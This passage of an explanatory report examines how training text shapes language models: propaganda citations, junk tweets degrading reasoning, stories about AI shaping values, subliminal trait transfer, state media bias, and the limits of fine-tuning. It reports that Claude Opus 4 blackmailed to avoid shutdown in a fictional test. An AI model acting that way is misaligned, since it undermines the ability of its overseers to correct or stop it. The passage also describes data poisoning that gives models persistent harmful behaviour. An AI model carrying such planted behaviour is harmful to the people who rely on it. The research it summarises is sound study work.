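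A copied claim can also reach a trusted site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found citations of Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. Many training corpora include Wikipedia, which was also the most cited domain in Allaham and Diakopoulos' study. A claim from one propaganda site could therefore reach a model through an encyclopedia, several news sites and an earlier chatbot's answer. Lawfare describes a similar process, in which a false story fills fringe outlets and AI systems that summarize those outlets then reinforce it.

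The audits of chatbots can't show how often models learn false claims in training, because a chatbot that searches the web may have found the claim there. Researchers could test training separately by looking for false claims about local events in the published corpus of an open model such as Olmo 3, then questioning the model about them with web search turned off. Accurate text should also affect what models learn. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found that a model's answers about false stories may improve greatly once fact-checking articles enter its training data.

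### Training on popular tweets

Poor text might also make a model worse at reasoning, whatever facts the text contains. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested this by giving four already trained models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, extra training on Twitter posts. The "junk" posts were very short tweets with more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while the comparison posts were longer tweets that nobody had liked, answered or shared. Each group contained 1.22 million tokens. Every model then received the same brief fine-tuning.

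The researchers also mixed the two groups in different proportions for one model, Llama 3 8B. The scores below are out of 100.

| Share of junk in the extra training | Science questions, answered step by step | Finding information in long texts |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training on tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

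At 20% junk, the losses compared with the control tweets were negligible, but at 100% they were large. In a second version, a language model picked out sensational or superficial tweets as the junk. The damage on these two tests then appeared only when junk made up all of the extra training. With 80% junk, the model scored 77.6 on the science questions, about the same as the original model. These results don't suggest that a moderate share of poor text ruins a model, at least if the rest is decent.

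The main fault was that the models stopped working through problems. Xing and colleagues found that the model trained only on junk gave no reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers to the science questions, plausibly because it had just learned from very short posts, though length can't be the whole explanation. Junk chosen only for its popularity lowered the science score by 16.6 points compared with its control group, while junk chosen only for its shortness lowered it by 10. It is unclear why popularity matters so much.

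The experiment is weaker evidence about machine-written web pages than its title suggests. The tweets date from 2021 to 2023, and the researchers did not choose them for being machine-written. A content farm's articles are usually long and fluent, so they may not teach a model to give short answers. The science test contains school questions, and the researchers did not directly test whether the models had forgotten facts or learned false ones.

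The order of training also matters. The tweets were only about one five-millionth the size of Olmo 3's main training mix, yet they had a large effect, probably because they came almost last. Developers normally train on web text first and carefully chosen material afterward, so the experiment more closely resembles a company that keeps updating a finished model with each week's posts.

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the damage with up to 50,000 examples of good answers. The gap between the damaged model and the original narrowed from about 23 points to 9 on long texts, but only from 20 to 17 on science questions. The repair used about six million tokens, very few by commercial standards, so the remaining gap doesn't prove that the damage is permanent.

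The extra training also changed Llama 3's answers to a personality test in which models choose what to do in described situations. Its score for psychopathy rose from 2 out of 100 to 76 after training on the popular tweets. But it rose to 40 after training on the control tweets, so about half of the increase came from training on tweets of any kind. With the sensational tweets, the score moved up and down as the share of junk increased. The test shows that a small amount of text can disturb a model's apparent character, but it doesn't show that the character reliably gets worse as the text does.

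### Stories about AI and how models behave

What people write about AI might also affect a model's values, meaning what it tends to favour and how it treats people. If most stories about AI in a base model's training data show the AI deceiving its makers, the model is likely to produce deceptive behaviour when a developer gives it the role of an AI system.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on corpora with different amounts of text about AI. Adding machine-written documents about badly behaved AI systems noticeably increased the models' bad behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved ones reduced their bad-behaviour score from 45% to 9%. Because the researchers controlled the corpus, they can be fairly sure that the text caused the difference. But they deliberately gave these documents extra weight,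 and the models are small by current standards.

Anthropic offers a similar explanation for why its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down in a fictional test scenario. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, ordinary web text shaped a commercial model's behaviour. To confirm this, Anthropic would have to train a similar model on a corpus without such stories. The suspected text is largely science fiction, much of which people wrote long before chatbots existed.

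Anthropic's researchers also tried to teach better behaviour with text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. It also helped to train on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories in which AI systems behave well.

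In these studies, the effect of machine-written text on models' values depended on the text's subject. Tice and colleagues made models behave worse with one set of machine-written documents and better with another. As more of the web becomes machine-written, models' behaviour could therefore improve, worsen or hardly change. Most machine-written pages are about boilers, recipes or software, not how an AI system should act.

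### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In some experiments, a model has picked up a trait from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers alone. The student sometimes acquires the obsession and, when asked for its favourite animal, answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

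If this happened with ordinary web text, filters would be of little use, because nothing in the text would look wrong. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student started from the same base model or closely related ones. This is probably because copies of a model share the same internal connections, so the adjustments that teach the student to imitate the teacher's slightly unusual numbers also move it towards the teacher's other behaviour. Training an unrelated model on the same numbers would adjust it differently.

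The web doesn't meet that condition well. Its machine-written text comes from many models, mixed with human text, and a newly trained base model doesn't normally start as a copy of any of them. An unwanted trait could more plausibly spread through a developer's own synthetic data. If a company fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model, the fine-tuned model could pick up the trait even after the company has checked every document.

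*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, subliminal learning is even less likely to happen in pretraining, which adjusts all the parameters. The claim could not be checked for the GPT models in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

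These experiments show that text can shape a model's values, but not that the machine-written text now on the web has done so, because in each case the researchers chose the text and how much of it the model received.

### State media in training data

The best evidence that existing web text has influenced commercial models concerns state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six linked studies. They first searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, and found that 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%.

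The researchers then further trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on such material. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with a similar writing system.

Commercial models show the pattern we would expect from this experiment. Nine people who compared answers without knowing the study's purpose judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75% of cases. A comparison of 37 countries found that where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government when answering in the local language.

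The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority that none of their studies could prove the claim on its own. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and censorship may also affect what ordinary people write. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) makes this point about Russian. Because Russia restricts what people may say about gay rights, for example, Russian web pages on the subject mostly give the official view, even if no government agency wrote them.

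Most of the commercial tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test of how well models have memorized state media. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase, newer models completed it much more often than older ones. This shows that newer models retain more of this text, but not that their answers agree with it.

Governments can exert this influence without machine-written text. They have produced state media for decades, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) has collected 118 million such articles. But cheap text could give smaller governments and private groups the same influence, because they could publish in dozens of languages without hiring translators. Unlike newspapers, they would also have good reason to let crawlers collect their articles.

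Developers can remove some of this material. The team behind TildeOpen, a model for European languages, filters Russian-language text especially strictly. It uses official lists of state-controlled sites and restricts some subjects altogether. Such filters work best against publishers already identified, so a new network of sites can get through for a while.

### How much later training overrides

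Fine-tuning has undone only part of these effects in practice, though in principle it could undo any of them. Tice and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the influence of stories about AI but did not remove it. Xing and colleagues cite earlier research in which manipulating 0.1% of the pretraining data gave a model harmful behaviors that persisted through later training.

Even 0.1% of Olmo 3's main mix would be 5.9 billion tokens. If the Pravda network's articles average 500 tokens, its entire output for 2024 comes to 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the mix. Much less than that would get into an English corpus, since the network publishes in many languages and often repeats the same stories. A campaign would find it easier to dominate one neglected subject than to reach a fixed share of the whole corpus.

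Fine-tuning works best on behaviour that developers are looking for, and even then it may work only narrowly. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on that test but not in separate audits. Developers could easily mistake such an improvement for a general one. Biases that nobody tests for are likely to survive. Developers have strong reasons to test whether a model would blackmail someone, but probably much weaker ones to test how it describes Turkmenistan's government in Turkmen.

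Wrong facts are harder to correct this way. Fine-tuning can train a model to express uncertainty or to search the web before answering, but general training in good behaviour doesn't supply facts such as how a council voted. A chatbot that learned the wrong result can give the right one only by retrieving an accurate report, so somebody must have attended the meeting, published what happened and let the chatbot access the page.
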